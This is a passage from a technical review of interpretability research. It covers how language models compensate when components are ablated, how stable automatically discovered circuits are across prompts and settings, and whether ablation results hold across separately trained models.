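In the two smallest models, the lead grew slightly after the ablation. The smallest compensated mainly through weaker suppression. The second smallest compensated mainly through other components, and a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among its attention heads. A researcher looking only at the output would call the removed heads useless in these two models and important in the largest. This shows that equally accurate models can react differently to ablation, but it doesn't measure variation between training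 runs, because the models differ in size.

### Every ablation as a dose

A single ablation can't show whether a compensating component switched on in response or was already subtracting from the signal and now subtracts proportionally less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* distinguishes the two by varying the size of the intervention. In its main experiment, four language models from different families judge whether a statement is true. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. The researchers first identified a "core" of one or two neurons in each model. Swapping the core's values between the paired statements removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict.

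Let a be a core neuron's value on the statement under study, a′ its value on the partner, m the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the neuron with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's value. Suppose the neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. On the true statement, replacing its value with 4 is a dose of 0, replacing it with 3 is a dose of −1, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −4. Any replacement value corresponds to some dose, but in an ordinary ablation the data determine the dose, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

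At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of a later neuron or direction. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the mirrored dose, and recorded how much of the margin this removed. A positive E means that the component supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

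The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. The researchers call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For one counterweight in the Mistral model, own is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 with the core intact and by 0.39 at the midpoint, and has almost no effect after a full swap. Someone running an ablation study would see this change as an improvement and call it compensation. On this account, the component was already opposing the core before the ablation, and the improvement is only the end of that opposition.

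A component that switched on would stay at its normal value at first and then rise. To check for this, the researchers fitted lines to measurements at three doses (1, 0 and −1), then took new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines were off by a median of 9% of each component's range at the new doses, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The paper counts these 68 as following the law, though the test it used for this count was whether the slope was nonzero, not whether the response followed a straight line.

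In GPT-2 small, the researchers applied the same doses to two of the name movers, using pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that lie in later layers, seven had a reliable slope and a roughly straight response. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup heads. A copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, while the five backup heads had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. One head had a clearly curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers controlled the copy-suppression head as well as the name movers.

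The size of γ can also be predicted from the weights alone. For each component, the researchers compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which the component reads the stream. Better-aligned components tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also tracks a component's effect in the intact model about as closely as it tracks the slope, so the researchers don't claim that it predicts the slope specifically.

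Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the reaction in the cases they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping in another active value needn't.

### How far the law reaches

These results count against the view that compensation is usually an accidental effect of dormant pathways. A component that passes on part of the core's signal on normal inputs also receives gradients for how it does so, which means the loss could shape its response within the normal range.

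The argument weakens outside that range. Responses flatten beyond a full swap, and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines past it. Zero ablation can fall far outside the range, as in the example with a dose of −4. Mean ablation gives doses centred near 0 when the reference prompts are balanced, but on some pairs the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. For the two name movers in GPT-2, mean ablation left the range on 8% and 40% of pairs. Even a dose within the range can put the core in conflict with the rest of the model.

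The straight line is also an approximation. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the held-out doses. Adding the curvature barely changes the slopes, so the evidence supports a gradual reaction, though not an exactly linear one.

The researchers chose these components because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. Many of the effects are tiny. In the Llama model, 12 of the 18 reliable slopes are 0.004 or smaller, compared with an average verdict margin of about 3.9. Interference weights also affect an intact model without serving any purpose, so finding a response before an ablation is not enough to show that training selected it.

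The paper leaves open the possibility that some components have almost no link to the core in the intact model and become active only under ablation ("nothing here rules it out").

### Are the backups dormant?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from exactly this possibility. Its proof uses a network in which a score is

q + (1 − q)·b

Here q is 1 while the main component is present and 0 after its removal, and the backup's output b is 1. In the intact network, removing the backup changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. We therefore can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component using any score based on its behaviour in the intact network. The zero derivative also means that the backup gets no gradient from the loss. Unless q was below 1 earlier in training, such a backup would be useful only by coincidence.

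The paper's method therefore measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the name movers are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Scores from the intact model reached 0.665 at best, so they largely missed the backups.

Khemais describes this finding as measured on nine models, but the comparison of scores covers only GPT-2 small. In all eight of the other models, the heads selected by the method completed a circuit for repeated text better than the same number of random heads. That supports the method more broadly, but it doesn't show how badly backups distort ordinary importance scores in those models.

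The two papers are easier to reconcile than their descriptions suggest. A component with own = 1 and γ = −0.4 contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is gone, so its contribution grows without anything switching it on. The backups in GPT-2 are also active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 logits. "Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for them, because they help the model both before and after the removal.

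Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads copy names on more general text. The heads also began copying names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. The researchers suggest that many heads can do a task such as copying a name, and that a head which does it also removes the signal that the task still needs doing. If an ablation prevents the head from removing that signal, a later head does the task instead. On this view, training shaped the copying on other prompts, which would explain why the model still produces a useful output from a state that never occurred in training.

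However, the fitted slopes may not account for the backups' whole response. The slopes of the five backup heads add up to about 0.3, so weakening the name movers' signal from 1 to 0 should raise the five heads' combined effect by about 0.3 logits. But removing all three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight backups by 1.11. The experiments used different interventions and measures, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much of the response the slopes miss.

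In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected backup heads but left it in place for everything else. The backups hardly reacted, although they had reacted clearly to the full ablation. They evidently respond to changes that other components pass on, and comparing the retrieval heads' weights with the backups' weights can't detect this indirect route. The case for a trained response is therefore stronger for components that suppress the removed signal than for backups.

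### What training with dropout would change

Dropout is a training method that sets random activations to zero at each step and usually scales up the rest to keep the average size the same. Training with dropout therefore computes the loss on some ablated states. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* rejects this explanation because the Chinchilla model was trained without any form of dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers. This shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout influenced GPT-2.

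In the toy network with the silent unit, setting the component's value h to zero left an output of v, a weight that had kept its random starting value. Suppose training sets h to zero on some examples, without rescaling, but keeps the original targets. These targets average 2.5, so a squared loss pushes v towards 2.5 in every run. Zeroing h on an input where h = 3 then lowers the output by 0.5 in all five runs, rather than by 2 to 4 as before.

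The ablation result is now reproducible, but it shows a small drop for a component that supplies the whole output in the intact network. Dropout would train the other parts to compensate, which would hide more of what the component does when it is present.

Ordinary dropout gives a network little training on whole-head ablation, because it drops numbers individually. If a head outputs 64 numbers and each is dropped with a probability of 10%, the probability of dropping all of them at once is 10⁻⁶⁴. Methods that drop whole heads or layers during training produce states much closer to those that researchers create by ablation.

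None of the studies in this section compared the same model trained with and without dropout, so they can't separate the effect of dropout from other differences between models. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that a kind of "natural dropout" could train networks to compensate even when dropout isn't used. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, networks that tolerate such failures would have an advantage. The researchers stress that they haven't tested this.

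## Do circuits stay the same when the same model is analysed again?

A circuit summarises the results of many thousands of small interventions as one list of connections. Each intervention is repeatable when the weights are fixed, so the list can change only if the researcher changes the prompts or the settings. It often changes a lot when they do, although the connections that are added or dropped don't always affect what the circuit computes.

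### From connection scores to a circuit

Most automatic methods score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the connections whose averages are largest in absolute value. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by the usual count. It has so many because each attention head has three separate inputs, and each input can receive the output of every earlier component.

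The exact score of a connection is its indirect effect, with the replacement value taken from a corrupted prompt. Méloux and colleagues put the cost of measuring it at two runs of the model per connection and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this cost by estimating the effect from a slope. If a connection has the value a in the normal run and a′ in the corrupted run, then

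EAP score = (a′ − a) × slope of the output score with respect to a, in the normal run

Two runs of the model give a and a′ for all connections, and one backward pass, as in training, gives all the slopes.

The estimate is accurate only where the output changes linearly. Suppose a connection with value a adds min(a, 1) to the output score. Overwriting a = 3 with a′ = 0 lowers the score by 1, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of 0. EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") instead averages the slope over several points between the two runs. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, which is a third of the range, and zero between 1 and 3, so the estimate is ⅓ × (0 − 3) = −1, which is correct.

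### How much the connections change

Méloux and colleagues found that, on single prompts in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its mean. When they approximated the score with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to a score that already varies.

Averaging removes most of this variation. If scores vary by half their mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by only 5%. But even small errors can change which connections are selected. Suppose the weakest connection included in the circuit has a true average of 1.00 and the strongest one excluded has 0.98. With independent errors of 5%, a new sample of 100 prompts would rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. If many connections lie close to the cutoff, a new sample will move many of them into or out of the circuit, though the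 strongest connections will stay.

The researchers measured the result with the Jaccard index, which divides the connections that two circuits share by all the connections in either. It is a strict measure. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. They used EAP-IG on the names task, on subject–verb agreement, and on a "greater-than" task, where the model has to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" with a later year. They varied the prompts in three ways:

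- bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement, so that some appear twice and about 37% are missing;
- new datasets of the same kind;
- paraphrases of the prompts.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
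| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. With the same method and settings, its circuit for verb agreement consisted of a single connection, so little could differ between analyses.

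Reusing the same prompts changed a circuit more than replacing them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But the tests may also have differed in other ways. In Llama-3.2-1B, the names circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the 0.561 is probably a poor guide to how much a circuit changes with fresh prompts.

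Changing the settings had larger effects. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, the researchers compared circuits from different settings with a reference circuit of 28 connections. When they inserted values from corrupted prompts instead of means, they got a circuit of 16 connections with an index of 0.571. This equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the reference. When they also took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, the circuit had 10 connections and the index fell to 0.086, so only three of the connections were in the reference. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the researchers could not have used a faithfulness test to choose between them.

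Most connections were left out of the circuit under every setting. Of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, only 464 appeared in any of the 330 circuits for the greater-than task. But just a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### What two analysts would report

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether such differences would change what a company tells a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of a system. Mahale considered two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different settings, and who could each defend their choice by citing a published implementation.

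The study covered the names task in GPT-2 small. It ran 15,840 analyses, combining six methods of scoring connections with different replacement values, corrupted prompts, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers contribute most and how widely the computation is spread. The threshold rule yielded no circuit in 52.3% of the analyses, which left 7,561 claims.

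Of all pairs of claims, 73.2% disagreed, compared with a maximum of 88.9% for nine possible claims. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers and involves many components. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in the late layers and involves few components.

Mahale proposes a test called filability. A claim is filable at tolerance α if at least 1 − α of all defensible analyses produce it. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses would need to produce the most common claim, about twice the share that did.

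Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of 0.001, and about 18% of pairs matched a circuit of one size with a circuit of the other. This partly explains why the median pair had an index of 0.04. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers.

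Even this lower figure combines two very different groups. At 5,000 connections or more, every circuit led to the same claim. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, in a breakdown that included size in the claim. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to understand would face much more disagreement than the combined figure of 27.1%.

The circuits that the methods found were still more stable than random circuits of equal size, for which 38.2% of pairs led to different claims about the layers. Without the control for size, random circuits look more stable, because 1,000 connections chosen at random touch every head and MLP layer in the model and so always lead to the same claim.

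In Mahale's study, the random seed only determines which prompts the analysis uses. Holding the seed fixed reduced the disagreement by 0.09 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced it by 13.8. The seed's small effect is compatible with the low bootstrap overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found, since many connections can change without moving the circuit from early to late layers. It also doesn't show that the choice of prompts has almost no effect by itself, because all the other settings still varied when the seed was fixed.

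The figures come from one model and one task, and 52% of the surviving analyses used the same evaluation metric. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it when the paper appeared.

### Different connections, same computation?

Two lists of connections can differ even if both describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They kept the task and the search method fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each model in each condition.

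The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, which made them look specialised, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions under the same condition also gave different circuits that did the same thing. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

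To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly found different circuits.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just the connections the search selected. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

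Mahale argues that the circuits in the grid were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to a random choice between the two names, and two circuits with random outputs will agree only by chance. Among the largest circuits, accuracy was about 95% and agreement about 92%, so the low kappa there mostly reflects differences in which few prompts they got wrong. The two studies also differ in that Makou and colleagues changed the inputs under one search method, while Mahale changed the search method. Some of Mahale's methods produced circuits that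 barely worked.

Quantities computed from a circuit can be more stable than the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B and turned them into vectors that reduce toxic or flattering answers when added to the model's activations. With a new sample of prompts, the toxicity circuits overlapped by 0.77 and the flattery circuits by 0.58. But the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and their effect on the model's behaviour was nearly the same. Each vector averages over many features, so exchanging a few connections hardly changes it.

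The Jaccard index also counts a difference in size as disagreement. *Circuit Condensation* therefore adds a measure called containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. On the names task, the median across seeds was 0.53 for the Jaccard index and 0.93 for containment. The method trains the model further, so these figures illustrate how the two measures differ but do not show how stable circuits are when the weights are fixed.

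### Better scores and different templates

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG averages its slopes. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the normal prompt in K small steps. Let aₖ be the value on a connection after k steps and gₖ the slope of the output score there. The scores, added up over k from 0 to K − 1, are

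EAP-IG score = sum of gₖ × (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP score = sum of gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, as if the value changed by the same amount at each step, whereas CEAP weights each slope by how far the value moved at that step.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a variable t goes from 0 to 1 as the input changes. One connection has the value t² and adds the square of that value to the output score, so it contributes 1. Another has the value t and adds 0.8t, so it contributes 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8, which ranks the weaker one first, while CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, as they do when a later component reads several earlier ones.

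CEAP and EAP-IG were compared on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, both methods were used to search for a circuit on each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000. The circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful.

A better score doesn't help if the model handles differently worded prompts differently. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit averaged over all the templates will therefore depend on the proportion of each kind of prompt in the dataset. Méloux and colleagues' average of 0.799 for paraphrases doesn't cover this case,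 because they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with mean overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits from different variants of one task. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one of their examples, a circuit found to encourage plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

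Their more reassuring conclusion concerns the extreme faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues had found on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign" because it mostly comes from dividing by a small number. They measure unfaithfulness as

|1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|

where the effect is how much the output score changes between the corrupted and the normal prompt. Suppose that the model's effect is 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the effects on another prompt are 0.9 and 0.6, the unfaithfulness is just 0.33, but the difference is larger. The researchers found this pattern in their data. Prompts with a weak effect had the worst scores, while the absolute difference tended to grow with the strength of the effect.

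This argument applies to faithfulness scores. It doesn't explain why the exact effect of a single connection varies by half its mean between prompts, since that effect isn't a ratio.

### Stability through voting

Another way to stabilise a circuit is to leave out the parts that change between runs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, each made by deleting every prompt with probability p. They include a component or connection if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and exclude it if more than a share τ reject it. Otherwise their method abstains, and the component or connection is also left out of the circuit.

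They derive a guarantee that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For the names task, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 9 for a set of 100 prompts. With probability pʳ, a random deletion removes all r of the changed prompts, and the edit then makes no difference. The edit can therefore change the share of runs that select a connection by at most 1 − pʳ. The formula keeps this change below τ − 0.5, so a connection selected in more than τ of the runs before the edit is still selected in more than half of them afterwards.

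This doesn't prove that the circuit stays the same. A connection that falls from above τ to just over one half can't switch from included to excluded, but it would still leave the circuit because the method would abstain on it.

Large values of r also have a drawback, because the strong guarantee then comes from individual runs that barely depend on the dataset. For the greater-than task, the researchers guarantee stability against 50 edits by deleting each of 100 prompts with probability p = 0.99. Each run then uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of random deletions would leave none.

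On the names task, voting produced a circuit with about 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG, without loss of accuracy. But 13% is still about 4,200 connections, far more than the 20 or so in the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the same task and model.

Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on an image classifier with 40 seeds for each of 100 image classes, and the circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average. The images stayed the same, and the seed determined only which of them each run deleted. With 1,000 runs, a component's share of the vote has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points near the 95% cutoff, so almost every component falls on the same side each time. The researchers describe the method as "stable by construction". The result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to settle the vote, but not that new images would give the same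 circuit. To test that, they searched again on images from other datasets. The overlaps were generally higher than without voting, although they varied widely in one dataset.

### A stable circuit that does not generalise

Circuits can overlap heavily without voting if the prompts are similar enough. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models tell people from things. After "The victim was examined by the", a model should predict a person, and after "The victim was blinded by the", a thing or an event. The researchers used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, with three different sets of prompts for each model. Each model's circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

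These values are much higher than most of the bootstrap results for the same family of methods. It probably helped that all the prompts followed one template, that each search used 500 of them, and that the researchers kept only prompts on which the model clearly succeeded.

The circuits were less stable when the task changed slightly. Punzo and colleagues replaced the common nouns among the possible answers with names, such as those of people and places, and searched again. At equal size, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only 0.39 to 0.68. They also tested the original circuits on new prompts with names as answers. The full models preferred the right kind of answer in 84% to 94% of cases, but the circuits did so in only 5% to 52%. Checking only the overlap between samples would not have revealed this failure.

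### Why stability is not correctness

A procedure can give the same wrong result every time. In the earlier example of a connection whose effect levels off, plain EAP estimates an effect of 0 on every prompt where the value is above 1, although overwriting the connection lowers the score by 1. Plain EAP will therefore leave this connection out of every circuit, however often the researcher resamples the prompts.

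Analyses can also agree because of an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in transformers that predict steps of mathematical proofs. The overlap between models was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads, but fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. They compared different models, but the same can happen when one model is analysed twice. If 50 heads tie for ten places and the software always takes those with the lowest index numbers, both analyses will select the same ten heads without any evidence that these matter more than the other 40.

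An accidental response to an intervention is just as repeatable. In the toy network with the silent unit, repeating zero ablation on the same trained model gives the same drop each time, even though the drop differs between training runs.

None of the overlaps from fixed models measures how circuits vary between training runs. A new seed selects different prompts in Mahale's grid, deletes different images in the vision experiments by Anani and colleagues, and draws a different set of 500 prompts in the animacy study. The weights are the same in every repetition. Even if the overlap were 1.0, a second model trained the same way from another seed could have a completely different circuit.

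## Do ablation results survive retraining the model?

When researchers retrain a model, the new copy usually learns the same functions, and an ablation usually changes its behaviour in the same direction. The size of the effect and the function's location in the network often differ. The evidence for this is limited because retraining is expensive. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that most circuit analyses cover one model, so researchers typically don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 small would also exist in a copy trained from another seed.

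### Matching heads between training runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 language models to see how similar their attention heads are. They used 26 architectures, counting a change of optimizer as a new architecture. They trained 24 of these, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 50 times each. They trained the other two, both 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, five times each.

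A head's number means nothing in another run. Swapping two heads in a layer leaves the model's function unchanged, so head 5 in one run may correspond to head 2 in the next. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by their attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier token:

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Compare a head in the first model with every head in the same layer of the second, using cosine similarity averaged over the prompts.
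3. Keep the highest similarity.
4. Repeat this for all the other training runs and average the results.

This average is the head's stability. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, mean stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was also near the middle in the other 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

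A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of a head's behaviour recurs. Attention weights are never negative and a token can't attend to later ones, so even unrelated heads have fairly similar patterns. Suppose one head always attends to the first token, while another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but part of the fall may be simple arithmetic.

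The dip in the middle layers may also be partly an artifact of the matching procedure, which allows several heads to match the same one. Heads in the same layer resembled one another most in early and late layers and least in the middle. A head with seven near-copies in its own layer is easy to match well in another run, while a head with an unusual pattern may have only one true counterpart.

Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads more alike across runs. The effect was clear in all models without MLP layers and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but small in shallower models with MLPs. The models' performance hardly changed. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability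 was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

The gain is consistent with weight decay removing remnants of the random initialization, but it would also appear if weight decay merely pulled every run towards the same small weights.

### Why similar attention doesn't guarantee a similar ablation effect

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or how removing its output affects later layers. In the toy network with the silent unit, the component was identical in all five training runs, but zeroing it caused drops ranging from 2 to 4.

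Bali and colleagues ablated heads in only one training run per architecture. They zeroed each head in turn, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in deeper layers, where zeroing unstable heads did more damage than zeroing stable ones in the same layer. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so the trend across layers is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

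If the trend is real, the heads that look most important in the later layers would be the least likely to have a close counterpart in another run, which would complicate ablation studies. The researchers never ablated the counterparts, so the test can't show whether matched heads have equal effects.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes instead that models from different training runs learn the same features but represent them in rotated coordinates. It predicts that, once researchers correct for the rotation, activation-based tools will transfer between runs better than component ablations.

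However, a rotation alone can't explain why ablating a whole head would have different effects in two models. If the models differed only by a rotation of the residual stream and of every weight that reads from it or writes to it, zeroing a head would remove the same information in both, apart from details of the normalisation. The rotation does matter for ablating a single direction, because a direction found in one model is meaningless in the other until the two are aligned.

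Even without retraining the model, a sparse autoencoder trained from a different seed may not find the same directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reviews work finding that only some features have a match in other runs, but that the features that rarely match tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur. Ablating a whole subspace might therefore be more repeatable than ablating one direction in it.

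### The same intervention in several language models

Direct evidence comes from studies that repeat an intervention in separately trained models. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the names task through training. Pythia models go through an early phase in which they rank the repeated name above the correct one. They looked for this phase in nine 160-million-parameter models from PolyPythia, a collection of retrained Pythia models. Three differed in random seed, three in data order and three in initial weights.

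All nine models went through the phase. At their lowest point they chose the right name in 27.7% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. At that checkpoint, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a third name. In every run, this raised the right name's score relative to the repeated name's, by between 0.58 and 1.51 logits (mean 1.076, standard deviation 0.267). The average gain was 0.94 for the models that differed in seed, 1.21 for data order and 1.08 for initial weights, but with three models in each group these differences mean little.

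This edit replaces the prompt with an ordinary sentence, so unlike an ablation, it doesn't put any layer in an artificial state. The standard deviation, about a quarter of the mean, therefore gives a rough idea of how much training runs can differ even when nobody overwrites an activation. That figure comes from early in training, though, and finished models may vary more or less.

Dahiya and Blondin also changed activations inside two pairs of separately trained models. One pair is the official Pythia-160M and another model with the same architecture, and the other is two GPT-2 models. The table shows the change in the right name's lead, in logits.

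| Intervention | Models | Effect in each run | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in place of the name-copying heads' outputs, early in training | Pythia-160M | +0.80, +0.18 | 4.5 |
| Values from a matched prompt in the first MLP layer, early in training | GPT-2 | +1.12, +1.47 | 1.3 |
| The same, at the end of training | GPT-2 | −4.08, −4.61 | 1.1 |
| Replacing the main head that suppresses the repeated name, at the end of training | GPT-2 | −1.93, −1.51 | 1.3 |

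The effects within each pair have the same direction. They differ most in size for the copying heads, which the researchers had to search for. The same selection procedure picked 21 of 144 heads in one model and 12 in the other, and the lowest point came at a different step of training. The 4.5-fold difference in size therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the search. The first MLP layer needs no search because it is in the same place in every model, and its effects were much closer in size.

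The suppressing head is in a different position in each GPT-2 model. A researcher who found it in one training run and zeroed the same position in the other would have tested a different head.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found that the position of an important head also varied across nine retrained versions of Pythia-14M. They studied how models use a word such as "marinated" or "friendly" to settle the meaning of "lamb". In all nine versions, this ability improved sharply at similar training steps, and the attention of the most relevant heads rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the rest.

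Rivière and Trott ran their ablations only on the main release of the model. They replaced the weights that determine where two attention heads attend, either with zeros or with their values from the first training step. They then measured the share of variance in human judgements of meaning that the model's representations explained, which was 0.15 for the intact model after training. Averaged over training, zeroing the weights lowered this share by 0.03 more than doing the same to control heads, and restoring the nearly random early weights lowered it by 0.05 more. Because the effect depended this much on the replacement values within one model, comparisons between runs have to use the same replacement.

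*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) trained a policy, the part that chooses actions in a control task, on top of a frozen 31-billion-parameter language model. It repeated this with five seeds and compared the damage from ablating a head predicted to be important with the damage from ablating a control head. Because the language model was frozen, the ablated heads were the same in every run.

Ablating the predicted head did more damage in all five runs, but the ratio between the two effects ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, with a mean of 1.82. The language model, including the head, was identical across runs, so the variation must come from the retrained policy or from measurement noise. Noise probably explains part of it, since the first run used only 30 episodes. That run also had the highest ratio, so reporting it alone would have given a ratio far above the five-run mean.

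### Small networks trained many times

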